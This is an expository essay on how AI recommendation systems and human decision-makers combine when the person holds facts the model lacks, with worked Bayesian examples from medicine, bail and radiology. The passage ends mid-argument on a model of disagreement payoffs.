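# Dialogue between people and AI advisers when the person knows something the AI does not

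## The problem and a worked example

AI systems advise people on decisions in medicine, hiring, criminal justice and many other fields. Often the system only makes a recommendation, and a doctor, manager or judge decides. Organisations that work this way usually hope for complementarity, meaning that the person and the AI together make better decisions than either would alone. They hope for this partly because the person often has information the AI lacks.

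A doctor has to choose between two treatments, and an AI model recommends treatment A based on the patient's record. During the consultation, the patient mentions a drug he began taking last week that is not in the record. The doctor has reason to think the drug matters to the choice, but the model did not take it into account. She has to decide how much to rely on the recommendation now, and whether to tell the model about the drug.

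The recommender is the AI system that advises in such a case. Private information means facts relevant to the decision that the person has and the AI does not. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2022) uses a related term, "unobservable", for a feature that may affect the outcome but is not among the model's inputs. The two terms overlap but are not equivalent. A tumour that nobody has detected is unobservable to the model, but it is not the doctor's private information, because she does not know about it either.

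McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) formalize the situation in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*. An algorithm maps features X to a recommendation. The person sees the recommendation, may also have private information U, and then decides. The best possible decision depends on both X and U, but an algorithm acting alone could only make the best decision given X. Advice is one-way if the person can follow the recommendation or depart from it but cannot reply to it. A decision that departs from the recommendation is an override.

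### Why the model lacks the fact

Sometimes nobody has recorded the fact where the model can read it. Medication lists often have such gaps. *Medication-Related Problems in Liver Transplant Recipients in the Outpatient Setting*, a Dutch cohort study, compared the hospital's records with what 64 patients actually took and found at least one discrepancy for 37 of them. Most were drugs that the patient used but the record lacked, such as an inhaler that a general practitioner had started. A doctor who took part in *Using a Living Lab to Refine an Electronic Prescribing Workflow* pointed out that drugs bought online would also be missing unless patients could enter them. In other cases the data exist but the model does not receive them. Holstein and colleagues mention an algorithm that uses EEG signals to predict the recovery of comatose patients after cardiac arrest, while the physician may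 also have a series of test results. Gaps like these are the easiest to close, since someone can add a field or connect a database, but until then the information can affect the decision only through the doctor.

Other facts are hard to record as data. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a patient's reaction to touch, which a doctor notices but can hardly encode as a model input. Even a fact that is easy to state may have no code in the record system. *Improving stroke prevention in patients with atrial fibrillation* describes turning a clinical guideline into software rules for general practitioners, and reports that their record system had no code for bleeding at the back of the eye. If an adviser accepts free text, the doctor doesn't need a code but still has to put the observation into words.

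Bordt and von Luxburg (2020), in *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity*, doubt that better data collection can ever remove the problem. They argue that developers increasingly deploy machine learning in social settings, where researchers have long accepted that they cannot collect every relevant variable. Iakovlev and Liang (2024), in *The Value of Context*, compare an algorithm that looks at the same features for everybody with a human evaluator who chooses what to look at for each person. They show theoretically that extra features for the algorithm generally outweigh the benefit of this flexibility, unless the individual choosing between the two knows precisely how the features relate to one another. This is still a good reason to widen a model's inputs where possible, but it has less bearing on a case in which somebody already knows what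 one particular fact implies.

Finally, the fact may have arisen after training. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) describes a sepsis-alerting model that the University of Michigan Hospital had to deactivate in April 2020, when the coronavirus pandemic changed the mix of patients and the model began to raise false alerts. The model still received its usual inputs, but a fever no longer pointed to bacterial sepsis as it had before. This is distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model was trained on and the cases it is now used on. Because the shift affects many patients at once, a correction for one patient does not fix it.

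### The two-treatment example

Suppose that for each patient either A or B is the better treatment, and that the model gives A an 80% chance of being better. Suppose also that the model is calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) gives the example of a forecaster. In the long run, 30% of the events to which the forecaster assigns a 30% chance should happen. Here, calibration means that A is better for 80% of the patients for whom the model gives A an 80% chance.

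The doctor knows whether the patient has recently started another drug, which may interfere with A. Among patients for whom the AI gives this output, 5% of those for whom A is better have started the drug, compared with 60% of those for whom B is better. For 1,000 such patients, the numbers are as follows.

| | Recently started the drug | Has not started it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is better | 40 | 760 | 800 |
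| B is better | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Total | 160 | 840 | 1,000 |

The doctor's patient belongs in the first column. Of the 160 people there, A is better for 40, which is 25%.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer without the table, and its odds form is the most convenient one for a conversation, because it keeps the model's opinion and the new fact apart. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) explains, the odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. To update, one multiplies:

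new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

An 80% probability for A means odds of 0.80 / 0.20 = 4. The likelihood ratio of the drug, for A against B, is 0.05 / 0.60 = 1/12. The new odds are therefore 4 × 1/12 = 1/3, which is a probability of (1/3) / (1 + 1/3) = 25%.

The absence of the drug is also evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.40 = 2.375. This raises the odds of A from 4 to 9.5 and its probability to about 90%. So the doctor learns something from every patient she asks, including those who have not started a new drug.

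The 5% and the 60% have to hold among patients for whom the model's output is 80%, and figures from the general population may not apply to them. If the record contains a blood value that the drug alters, the model's output may already reflect part of the drug's effect. A doctor who then applied the full factor of twelve would count that part twice.

The 80% and 25% figures can both be correct for one patient because they describe different groups to which he belongs: everyone with this output from the model, and those among them who have started the drug. Philosophers call the choice between such groups the reference class problem. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that it is not really a problem, since one can choose a prediction method that promises calibration on the sets one cares about. For the treatment decision, the doctor should care about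 the narrower group because she knows the patient is in it.

Calibration therefore guarantees less than people often assume. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) describes a calibrated cancer model that assigns a group of people a risk of 60%, although everyone in one part of the group has cancer and only 20% of another part do. The paper calls this error the grouping loss. The subgroups differ in features that the model receives, so an analyst with the model's inputs can at least look for them. The drug is a worse case, because no analysis of the inputs alone would reveal it. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes several levels of calibration and calls the strictest one utopian, because it requires predictions to be right for every combination of predictor values. Even a model that reached that level could give this patient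 80%, since the drug is not one of its predictors.

Using the fact raises the doctor's share of correct choices from 80% to 88%. A doctor who always follows the model chooses A for all 1,000 patients and is right for 800. A doctor who also uses the fact chooses A for the 840 patients without the drug and is right for 760 of them. She chooses B for the 160 who have started the drug and is right for 120, which brings her total to 880. The whole gain comes from those 160 patients, among whom the share of correct choices rises from 25% to 75%, because the doctor and the model agree on everyone else.

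The eight-point gain depends on the fact being strong enough to reverse the doctor's choice, which takes a likelihood ratio below 1/4 when the starting odds are 4. A weaker fact would improve her estimate without changing her decisions. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) notes that additional private information can only reduce the expected squared error of someone who updates by Bayes' rule. In the example, that error falls from 0.16 to about 0.10. But the guarantee applies only to people who weigh the fact correctly, and doctors may not.

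### Facts about the world and the person's own goals

The drug is a fact about the world that changes the probability that A is better. People also know what they want and what they can accept. Lin, Tomlin and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-Oriented Dialogue for Human-AI Collaboration*, study tasks such as travel planning, where the assistant has the database of places and prices and the user has preferences and constraints that are not in the system. McLaughlin and Spiess also allow for a decision-maker whose objective differs from that of the system's designer.

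Suppose the model also gives A 80% for a second patient. The doctor does not know whether he has started the drug, but he tells her that he dreads a side effect of A. The 80% stays where it is, because his dread is no evidence about which treatment works better by the measure the model uses. What changes is the cost of each mistake. McLaughlin and Spiess give the standard rule for a choice of this kind, and applied here it means choosing A only if its probability is at least

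cost of wrongly choosing A / (cost of wrongly choosing A + cost of wrongly choosing B).

If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold for choosing A is 50%, and its 80% probability is well above that. B becomes the right choice once wrongly choosing A is more than four times as bad as wrongly choosing B. A constraint can rule out A whatever its probability, for example if the patient cannot travel to the clinic where he would receive it.

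A designer has to distinguish preferences from facts, because they call for different revisions. A system that treats every preference as evidence will conclude that B works better than it does, and one that treats every fact as a preference will keep giving a figure of 80% to patients whose actual figure is 25%. Some statements are both. A patient who says he hates injections is expressing a preference and also hinting that he may skip them, which would affect how well the treatment works.

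### Three paths for the same patient

The doctor whose patient has started the drug can follow the model's advice, override it without comment, or tell the model about the drug and ask again.

If she follows the model, the patient receives A, which has only a 25% probability of being the better treatment. The system gets no information about the drug, because it can store only a recommendation, a matching decision and perhaps an outcome. If A turns out badly, the case looks like one of the expected 20% in which the model is wrong. Even if someone later established the better treatment for all 1,000 patients, A would prove better for 800 of them, so an audit would show no problem with the model's calibration.

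If she overrides silently, the patient receives B and has a 75% chance of the better treatment. As in Bordt and von Luxburg's model, the machine can observe her action and its result but not her private information, though the override is a clue to it. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes methods that use a person's intended action as a signal about factors the system cannot observe. *Compliance-Aware Bandits* (2016) makes a similar point with an example in which rich patients always take a treatment and poor ones take it only on prescription, so whether patients comply partly reveals a difference that nobody measured.

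An override's value as a clue depends on why doctors override. If they chose B for every patient on the drug and for nobody else, an override would be as informative as knowing about the drug, and would lower the probability that A is better to 25%. If they also overrode for one in ten of the other patients, for reasons unrelated to which treatment is better, they would override in 14.5% of cases where A is better and 64% of cases where B is better. An override would then lower the probability that A is better only to about 48%. The system would also need many cases with known outcomes to work this out, and it still could not identify the drug.

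Bordt and von Luxburg prove that learning under these conditions can be slow. They measure regret, the total shortfall against the best available rule. When the two sides share all their information and know each other's possible rules, regret need only grow with the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidate advising rules. With private information, it can grow in the worst case with the square root of that number. Going from a thousand candidate rules to a million multiplies the first quantity by about 1.4 and the second by about 32.

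Asking for a reason does not help much if the answer is empty. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, an audit of two Saudi Arabian hospitals, found that staff selected no reason for 37.7% of the alerts they overrode. The most common choice from the menu, at 43.3%, was "physician approved override", which only repeats that an override took place. Staff typed an explanation for fewer than 0.5%, and about two thirds of those entries were meaningless characters. Medication alerts arrive in great numbers, however, and a doctor may respond more carefully to a single treatment recommendation.

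If the doctor tells the system about the drug, it can revise A to 25% and recommend B. The patient then gets the same treatment as if the doctor had silently overridden the system. The conversation can change his treatment when the doctor knows about the drug but misjudges how much it matters. A doctor who believed the drug was only three times as common among patients who do better on B as among those who do better on A would arrive at 57% for A and keep the wrong treatment. A system with good data on the drug could correct her, but it would need a way to take in the fact and a source for the 5% and 60% figures. A predictor with a fixed list of inputs has neither, and would return 80% again.

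Stating the reason also lets the adviser check it. *End-users feedback and perceptions* studies a hospital service in which pharmacists send medication advice to doctors. It reports that doctors often rejected advice for an additional clinical reason. Some of these reasons, such as bleeding or difficulty swallowing, could be missing from the record, and others had no good evidence behind them. The study favours telephoning the prescriber whenever a doctor does not accept the advice, and a call can uncover both kinds of reason.

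After the exchange, the system can use the fact for this patient, at least until the conversation ends. If the doctor also enters the drug in the patient's record, the next recommendation for that patient, such as a dose, can take it into account. To learn what the drug implies for other patients, the system would need many such entries, together with the patients' outcomes.

All of this assumes that the doctor can put what she knows into words, which she may not be able to do with a patient's reaction to touch. For such cases, Collina and colleagues propose an agreement protocol, in which the doctor and the model take turns giving their predictions or preferred actions until these are close.

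## Finding out whether the person knows something the model does not

A doctor who departs from a model's recommendation may know about a new drug that the model does not know about, or she may be wrong. It is worth finding out which happens more often before building a conversation around what she knows. Comparing her accuracy with the model's can give a misleading answer.

Suppose the doctor in the worked example chooses B for all 160 patients who have started the drug and also, for no good reason, for a quarter of the other 840. She is right for 710 of the 1,000 patients, while the model is right for 800. Yet her choices carry information about the drug. A is better for about 90% of the patients to whom she gives A, and for only 62% of those to whom she gives B. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) gives a formal example of the same kind. An expert applies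 a crude rule of thumb to two quantities, while an algorithm has access to only one of them but uses it precisely, and the algorithm can be more accurate.

### Swapping decisions between look-alike patients

Alur and colleagues propose an audit that needs only past cases with the model's inputs, the person's decision and the outcome. The analyst doesn't have to know what the private information is. The null hypothesis is that the person's decision and the outcome are statistically independent given the model's inputs. If a doctor uses nothing beyond the record, swapping her recorded decisions for two patients with identical records would not, on average, change how well those decisions match the outcomes.

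The analyst therefore pairs patients with identical inputs, swaps the doctor's two decisions in each pair with a probability of one half, and counts the mistakes again. After repeating this many times, the analyst checks how often the shuffled decisions do as well as the real ones. If they rarely do, the doctor was probably using information that was not in the inputs.

The following invented table has eight such pairs. Each entry gives the treatment the doctor chose, then the one that was actually better.

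| Pair | First patient (chosen / better) | Second patient (chosen / better) | Mistakes in each pair as recorded | Mistakes in each pair after a swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | A / A | B / B | 0 | 2 |
| 6 | A / B | B / A | 2 | 0 |
| 7 | A / A | A / B | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | A / A | B / A | 1 | 1 |

The doctor made 4 mistakes with these 16 patients, and random swapping would produce 8 on average. Pairs 7 and 8 don't affect the result, because a swap changes the number of mistakes only if the doctor chose differently for the two patients and different treatments were better for them. Under random swapping, each of the other six pairs is equally likely to be right or wrong. The chance of getting all six right is 1/64, and the chance of getting exactly one wrong, as the doctor did, is 6/64. The audit breaks ties at random, so half of that 6/64 counts, and the p-value is 1/64 + 3/64, or about 6%.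 This is suggestive but slightly above the usual 5% threshold.

Alur and colleagues applied the audit to 3,617 emergency patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. Hospitals use the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which combines nine characteristics such as blood pressure and haemoglobin, to help decide whom to admit. The score doesn't account for blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely and may also be missing from the patient's record. The study treated each admission as a prediction that the patient would need urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, die within 30 days, or return within 30 days of being sent home.

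By that standard the physicians were right in 55% of cases. They admitted 86% of patients, although only about 42% had one of these outcomes. A rule that admitted everyone with a score above 1 was right in 60% of cases and caught 98% of the bad outcomes, while the physicians caught 99%. From these figures alone, a reader might conclude that the physicians had nothing to add.

In the audit, swapping the decisions within 1,000 pairs with identical inputs increased the number of mistakes in 42 pairs and reduced it in 2 (p < 0.001), which suggests that the person knew something the model did not. Only those 44 pairs were informative, so this kind of audit needs a lot of data. With 100 pairs, the split was five to one, as in the invented table, and the p-value was 0.061.

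When a model has many inputs, few pairs of patients match on all of them. An analyst can pair similar patients instead, but then the doctor may be reacting to a recorded difference between them, and the analyst could wrongly conclude that she has private information. The analyst can also match patients on the model's output alone. This shows whether the doctor adds anything to this particular model, though a better model with the same inputs might add as much.

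### Groups of cases that look the same to a model

Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, avoid the need for matching pairs. They start from a class of models an organisation could realistically use, such as all decision trees up to a certain size, and divide the cases into groups within which no model in the class is much help in predicting the outcome. Formally, in each group the covariance between the outcome and any such model's prediction is at most a small number α. If the person's judgement still covaries with the outcome inside a group, it adds information the models lack.

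The method also improves prediction. Within each group, the analyst fits a simple regression of the outcome on the person's judgement. Alur and colleagues prove that the regression's expected squared error is lower than that of any model in the class by at least 4 × covariance² − 2α.

The 1,000 patients in the worked example form such a group, with α equal to zero, if no available model can separate them further. The outcome is 1 when A is better and 0 when B is, and the doctor's choice is 1 when she picks A and 0 when she picks B. A is better in 80% of cases. The doctor who is right for 710 patients picks A in 63% of cases, and in 57% she picks A and it is better. The covariance is 0.57 − 0.80 × 0.63 = 0.066, which guarantees a reduction of about 0.017 from the model's squared error of 0.16. Knowing about the drug itself would reduce the error to about 0.10, so her choices are a poor substitute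 for the fact behind them. They would not change any patient's treatment either, because A still has a 62% chance of being better when she picks B. Asking for her reasons when she picks B could therefore be far more useful than only recording the choice.

Alur and colleagues compared three radiologists with eight leading models at detecting a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. Over all 500 images, the radiologists were no better than the models. But every model reported a collapse on 148 of the images, nearly 30%. In this group, the radiologists correctly cleared between 19% and 48% of the patients who had no collapse, and missed between 7% and 27% of those who had one. By a standard measure, all three radiologists' diagnoses correlated more closely with the correct ones than any model's did.

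However, the radiologists saw only the X-ray, so their advantage must have come from reading the same image differently, not from private information as defined here. The method can detect that a person adds something, but it can't identify the source. This matters to a designer because asking about missing facts would not bring out a better reading of the image.

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, took the same approach to the bleeding patients, dividing them into seven groups. Within groups, the physicians' decisions contained information about outcomes, but adding them reduced the squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference that was not statistically significant. One possible policy left decisions to physicians in one group and made the same decision for every patient within each of the other groups. This policy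 automated 86% of decisions and reduced unnecessary admissions from 77% to 54% of patients who had no bad outcome. But it caught only 97.4% of bad outcomes, below the 99% that guidelines call for.

### When only the chosen option has an outcome

The invented table assumes that somebody knows which treatment was better for each patient. In practice, when a patient receives B, nobody observes how he would have done on A. The bleeding study largely avoids this problem, because a different specialist usually decided on urgent treatment and the hospitals could see whether discharged patients came back. For many other decisions, more of the information about outcomes is missing.

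In bail decisions, for example, a judge who detains a defendant never learns whether he would have appeared in court. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges overrode an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain in 18% of cases. The share of judges who do worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on how many of the detained defendants one assumes would have appeared.

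To narrow this range, Angelova and colleagues relied on the court's almost random assignment of cases among the judges on a given shift, which meant that different judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a certain risk score, so their cases show roughly how the whole group would behave if released. The researchers extrapolated from these cases to a release rate of 100%. They repeated this for different risk scores to estimate the rate of misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) that the algorithm would have produced at each release rate.

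They then compared every judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. This removes overrides that reflect only a stricter or more lenient policy, which show different goals rather than knowledge about the defendant. The comparison still depends on the extrapolation, but the results changed little under alternative methods.

About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of defendants at random. Overall, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm.

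Child-welfare hotlines have a similar gap. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) describes a model in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that estimates how likely an investigation is to end with a child's removal from home. No one can observe that outcome if staff do not refer the call for investigation. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), an early field study, found that hotline staff followed the model's risk scores less often when the scores shown were incorrect, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override them. Something other than the score must have guided the staff, but it could have been either the call itself or records that the model also used.

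The audit is also harder when the decision changes the outcome. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to a programme at Georgia State University, where software flags students at risk of dropping out and advisers decide how to help. The advisers logged 5,269 meetings, choosing from 20 types of intervention, such as a schedule correction or a referral to career counselling. Five of the 20 types were statistically linked to students' later grades or persistence in ways that the available data could not explain. From this, the study estimates that about two thirds of all interventions plausibly drew on knowledge that an algorithm would lack.

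Schechtman and colleagues prove that observational data alone cannot establish that advisers were choosing the right students for each intervention. If career counselling helps everybody, for example, students who are referred to it will do better than similar students who are not, even if advisers choose them by lot. The advisers' written comments give some support to the idea that they were choosing well, since the comments mention money problems, career plans and personal circumstances. For treatments A and B, a cleaner test would be to ask doctors to predict how each patient will do and then assign the treatment at random, where that is ethical.

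### The people and cases behind an average

An organisation that looked only at the average bail judge would abolish overrides and lose what the best judges contribute. Angelova and colleagues found that better and worse judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar in the data. They seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and the worse judges to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing that somebody else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

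It would be hard to identify the better judges in advance. Judges' performance was fairly stable over time, but the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to rank them reliably. Years of experience did not predict performance. The only significant predictor was a background in law enforcement, which predicted worse results. It may be easier to ask every judge about the factors that the better ones consider. The judges usually decided from a written report before speaking to the defendant, so much of the information the algorithm lacked was already in writing. A judge who questioned defendants at length might have more to add.

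Averages can also hide differences between cases. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that varied whether professional radiologists received AI predictions and whether they received contextual information about the patient that the AI did not have. The contextual information improved their performance, but on average the AI predictions did not. *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025), an interview with one of the researchers, reports that the AI alone was more accurate than about three quarters of the radiologists. Its predictions helped them when it was confident and made them less accurate when it was uncertain, so the average effect was close to zero. Part of the reason is that the radiologists treated the AI's reading as independent of their own, although both came from the same image.

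This experiment measures the value of private information more directly than an audit of past decisions can. The researchers controlled who received the information, so they did not have to infer from the radiologists' choices whether they had it.

### What the result means for the design

After a positive audit, the designer should first try to find out what people were using. Case notes and surveys are a reasonable place to start. If it is a simple fact, such as whether a patient takes blood thinners, adding a field to the form is easier than building a dialogue. If people read the same data better than the model does, there may be no fact to ask for, and the designer should improve the model or let the two exchange judgements. Dialogue is most promising when the relevant fact varies from case to case, or when people have useful knowledge but act on it badly, like the doctor who is right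 for only 710 patients.

A negative audit is harder to interpret. The sample may be too small. In the bleeding study, the result missed the 5% threshold with 100 pairs but had a p-value of 0.003 with 250. The audit also tests what people did, which may differ from what they knew or could have found out. A doctor who never asks about new drugs will fail it, even if a prompt to ask would improve her decisions. A designer who suspects this can run an experiment like the one with the radiologists, giving the fact to some doctors and withholding it from others.

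If a large audit and an experiment both find nothing, there is little reason to build a dialogue to collect facts and a case for restricting overrides. Alur and colleagues warn against treating their test as a recommendation to automate, since there can be other reasons to keep a person in charge. An audit of accuracy also would not detect a patient's dread of a side effect, which his doctor should still ask about.

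Whether the person knows something the model does not will often vary between groups of cases, and the design can vary too. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) tested this with online participants who judged whether statements were true. The best policy automated the cases in which the AI was confident and gave people the rest, together with the AI's assessment. It did better than full automation, but collecting people's own probability estimates as well would have added almost nothing. The participants were laypeople relying on what they knew or could work out, so they were in a weaker position than a doctor whose patient has just told her about a drug.

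An audit can also go out of date when the model changes. The fact-checking experiment used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol, the best mix of people and AI would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. Even where both have something to add, they are harder to combine safely if the model is untested. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, show that someone who does not know how good an AI's predictions are can be sure of gaining from them if its errors tend to offset her own. When the errors tend to coincide, as they did for people and language models in the forecasting and social-science data they examined, a sure gain requires the AI to be better or the person to be worse. An organisation that replaces its model should therefore repeat the audit rather than rely on the old result.

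## How a recommendation can lead a person away from a correct decision

People who have information the model lacks may stop acting on it once they see a recommendation. The doctor whose patient has started the new drug should choose B, because A has only a 25% chance of being better. She might still choose A after seeing the model's recommendation. She could misjudge how much the recommendation adds to what she knows, worry about going against the advice and being wrong, or accept the advice without thinking the case through. One-way advice makes these mistakes hard to catch, because she has no occasion to mention the drug.

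### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose A and B are equally likely to be the better treatment before anyone looks at the record. The record contains a blood test result that is four times as common among patients for whom A is better as among those for whom B is better, and the model's 80% is based only on that result. The doctor has read the result too, so her odds for A are 4 before she considers the drug and 4 × 1/12 = 1/3 afterwards. She therefore plans to choose B.

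She then sees the model's output and treats it as an independent second opinion. She multiplies her odds by 4 again and gets 4/3, a probability of 57%, so she switches to A, even though the output contains nothing she didn't already know. Treating two sources as independent when they draw on the same evidence is called correlation neglect.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, show that the effect of AI advice is the difference between two quantities:

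reduction in the person's expected loss = value of the AI's added information − cost of combining it badly

The value of the added information is how much the expected loss would fall if a perfect reasoner who already had the person's information also saw the AI's output. The person's error is the average gap between the judgement she actually makes and the one a perfect reasoner would make from the same information. Advice hurts exactly when this error is larger than the value of the added information. This result holds for squared error and a wider family of loss functions, and it assumes that the person made the best use of her own information before seeing the advice.

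In the example, the value is zero. If the doctor counts the blood test twice for all 1,000 patients, her expected squared error rises from 0.102 to 0.123. For the 840 patients who have not started the drug, she is too confident in A (97% instead of 90%) but still chooses it. For the 160 who have started the drug, she switches to A and is right for 40 instead of 120. Her overall share of correct choices falls from 88% to 80%.

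Agreement between the person and the AI can mislead even more. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. The doctor and the AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. After one positive finding, the probability of disease is only 6.5%, but after two independent ones it is 83%. But if both reacted only to the same shadow on the same X-ray, the second finding adds nothing and the probability stays at 6.5%. A doctor who does not know what the AI based its finding on cannot tell which figure applies.

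To work out how much overlap is too much, Amin and colleagues model the evidence as many small, equally informative cues. The person has seen some of them and so has the AI. The overlap is the share of the AI's cues that the person has also seen. Precision measures the strength of each signal and is the inverse of its error variance. The person weighs the two signals by their precision but ignores the overlap. AI advice then makes her less accurate if the overlap is above one half and

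AI's precision < (prior precision + person's precision) × (2 × overlap − 1)

where the prior precision describes how much is known before either of them looks at the case. The following table applies the model to an overlap of two thirds, with the prior precision and the person's precision both set to 1. The entries are expected squared errors, so lower is better.

| AI's precision | Person alone | Person with AI, ignoring the overlap | Person with AI, allowing for the overlap | AI alone |
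|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.500 | 0.510 | 0.489 | 0.750 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.481 | 0.455 | 0.500 |
| 4/3 | 0.500 | 0.460 | 0.423 | 0.429 |

The weakest AI harms the person because she ignores the overlap. If she allowed for it, the AI would help her slightly. An AI as precise as she is helps her, and the two achieve complementarity. With the strongest AI, her assisted judgement is worse than the AI's own, but it would be better than the AI's if she allowed for the overlap. At these settings, a person who ignores the overlap cannot achieve complementarity at all if the overlap is above three quarters.

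The inequality implies that, at a given overlap, the more precise a person's own knowledge is, the stronger the AI has to be before its advice helps her. Amin and colleagues show that if a model keeps drawing on the same pool of sources, the share of its evidence that the person already has stays roughly constant as the model improves, so improving it won't reduce the overlap. They suggest training models to predict what people miss. An adviser could also disclose what it has and hasn't considered, so that the doctor knows the 80% already includes the blood test.

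### When departing from the advice costs more

A doctor can also have the right probability in mind and still choose the wrong treatment. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, study people for whom a mistake is worse for them if they made it against the recommendation. The extra harm falls on the doctor and makes no difference to the patient.

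Let an ordinary mistake cost 1 and a mistake against the recommendation cost 1 + d. Suppose the model recommends A, and the doctor believes that A is better with probability p. Choosing A has an expected cost of 1 − p, and choosing B has an expected cost of p × (1 + d). She therefore chooses A whenever

p ≥ 1 / (2 + d)

Without the extra penalty, the threshold is 50%. If d is 2, the threshold drops to 25%, which is the probability that A is better for a patient on the drug. So if a mistake made against the model's advice would be more than three times as bad for the doctor as an ordinary mistake, she will give such a patient A even though she correctly believes B would probably be better.

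If the extra loss is high enough, giving no recommendation can be better than giving even the best one. Suppose the doctor incurs a loss of 10 when she goes against the advice and is wrong, and she has read the record herself and knows who has started the drug. If the model recommends A for a patient on the drug, choosing B has an expected loss of 0.25 × 10 = 2.5, compared with 0.75 for A, so she chooses A. If it recommends B for a patient who is not on the drug, choosing A has an expected loss of 0.095 × 10 = 0.95, compared with 0.905 for B, so she chooses B. She also has no reason to depart from a recommendation that matches her own view, so she follows the model every time.

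The model can't tell these 1,000 patients apart, so it does best by recommending A for all of them. The doctor is then right for 800 patients, compared with 880 if she had no recommendation. No other way of assigning recommendations can close this gap, because only the doctor knows which patients have started the drug, and she no longer acts on that knowledge.

The general proof by McLaughlin and Spiess works in the same way. They consider a person who faces a very high extra penalty and whose private information is much more useful than the machine's. Without the penalty the result would be impossible, because someone who interprets a recommendation correctly can ignore it when it adds nothing. The distortion is small when the person is nearly certain, because the penalty applies only if she is wrong, so it matters most in difficult cases.

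People may be reluctant to go against a recommendation because doing so can be harder to defend. A doctor accused of malpractice has to show that she kept to accepted practice, which is easier if she followed the software. A manager can more easily defend a bad hire if the screening tool recommended the person. A judge may also be more reluctant to reject a recommendation to detain than one to release, since a mistaken release can become public while a mistaken detention stays hidden. McLaughlin and Spiess also derive this reluctance from loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, with the recommendation as the reference point. They cite a 2023 study by Albright as evidence that recommendations can do more than inform. The study isolated the effect of recommendations on bail decisions and found that they changed how judges weighed risks.

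One remedy is to let the system give a neutral answer when it is unsure. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that, if a neutral answer carries no extra penalty, some policy of this kind does at least as well as the person alone and the machine alone. The system can always stay neutral if the person alone is better, and always recommend its own choice if the machine alone is better. In the second case, the person will depart from the recommendation only when her evidence is strong enough to improve the result on average. Showing a risk score instead of a recommendation does not avoid the problem, because people may read a high score as advice. Withholding scores in the middle range can therefore improve decisions even though it removes information.

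### When a slightly better AI makes decisions worse

A similar fear of being wrong alone can make accuracy drop suddenly when an organisation improves its AI model. In *Working with AI*, Lagziel and Tsodikovich (2024) analyse a case in which a person and an AI each receive an independent signal about which of two states is true, and the person sees the AI's signal before deciding. The signals are independent, so correlation neglect does not cause the drop, and the person reasons correctly throughout.

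Take a group of patients for 60% of whom A is better. The doctor's own examination points to the better treatment 75% of the time, whichever treatment that is. When she and a moderately accurate AI disagree, she may fall back on the fact that A is better for most patients. She then chooses B only if both her examination and the AI favour it. Lagziel and Tsodikovich call this the guided strategy. With p for the share of patients who do better on A, h for the doctor's accuracy and a for the AI's, the probability of a correct decision is

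h + p × a × (1 − h) − (1 − p) × (1 − a) × h

The formula starts with the doctor's own accuracy. It adds the cases in which A is better and the AI corrects her mistake, and subtracts the cases in which B is better and the AI talks her out of the right answer.

Whether she uses this strategy depends on what she stands to gain or lose by disagreeing with the AI. Lagziel and Tsodikovich assume that, for any given decision and outcome, the person would rather the AI were wrong. An AI error makes her look superior if she is right and lets her share the blame if she is wrong. Only one of these motives has to be present. Suppose the doctor scores 1 for a correct decision, whether or not the AI agrees, −1 for a mistake she shares with the AI, and about −2.64 for a mistake she makes alone. Compared with agreeing, she gains 2 by disagreeing if she is right and loses 3.64 if she is wrong, a ratio of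 0.55.

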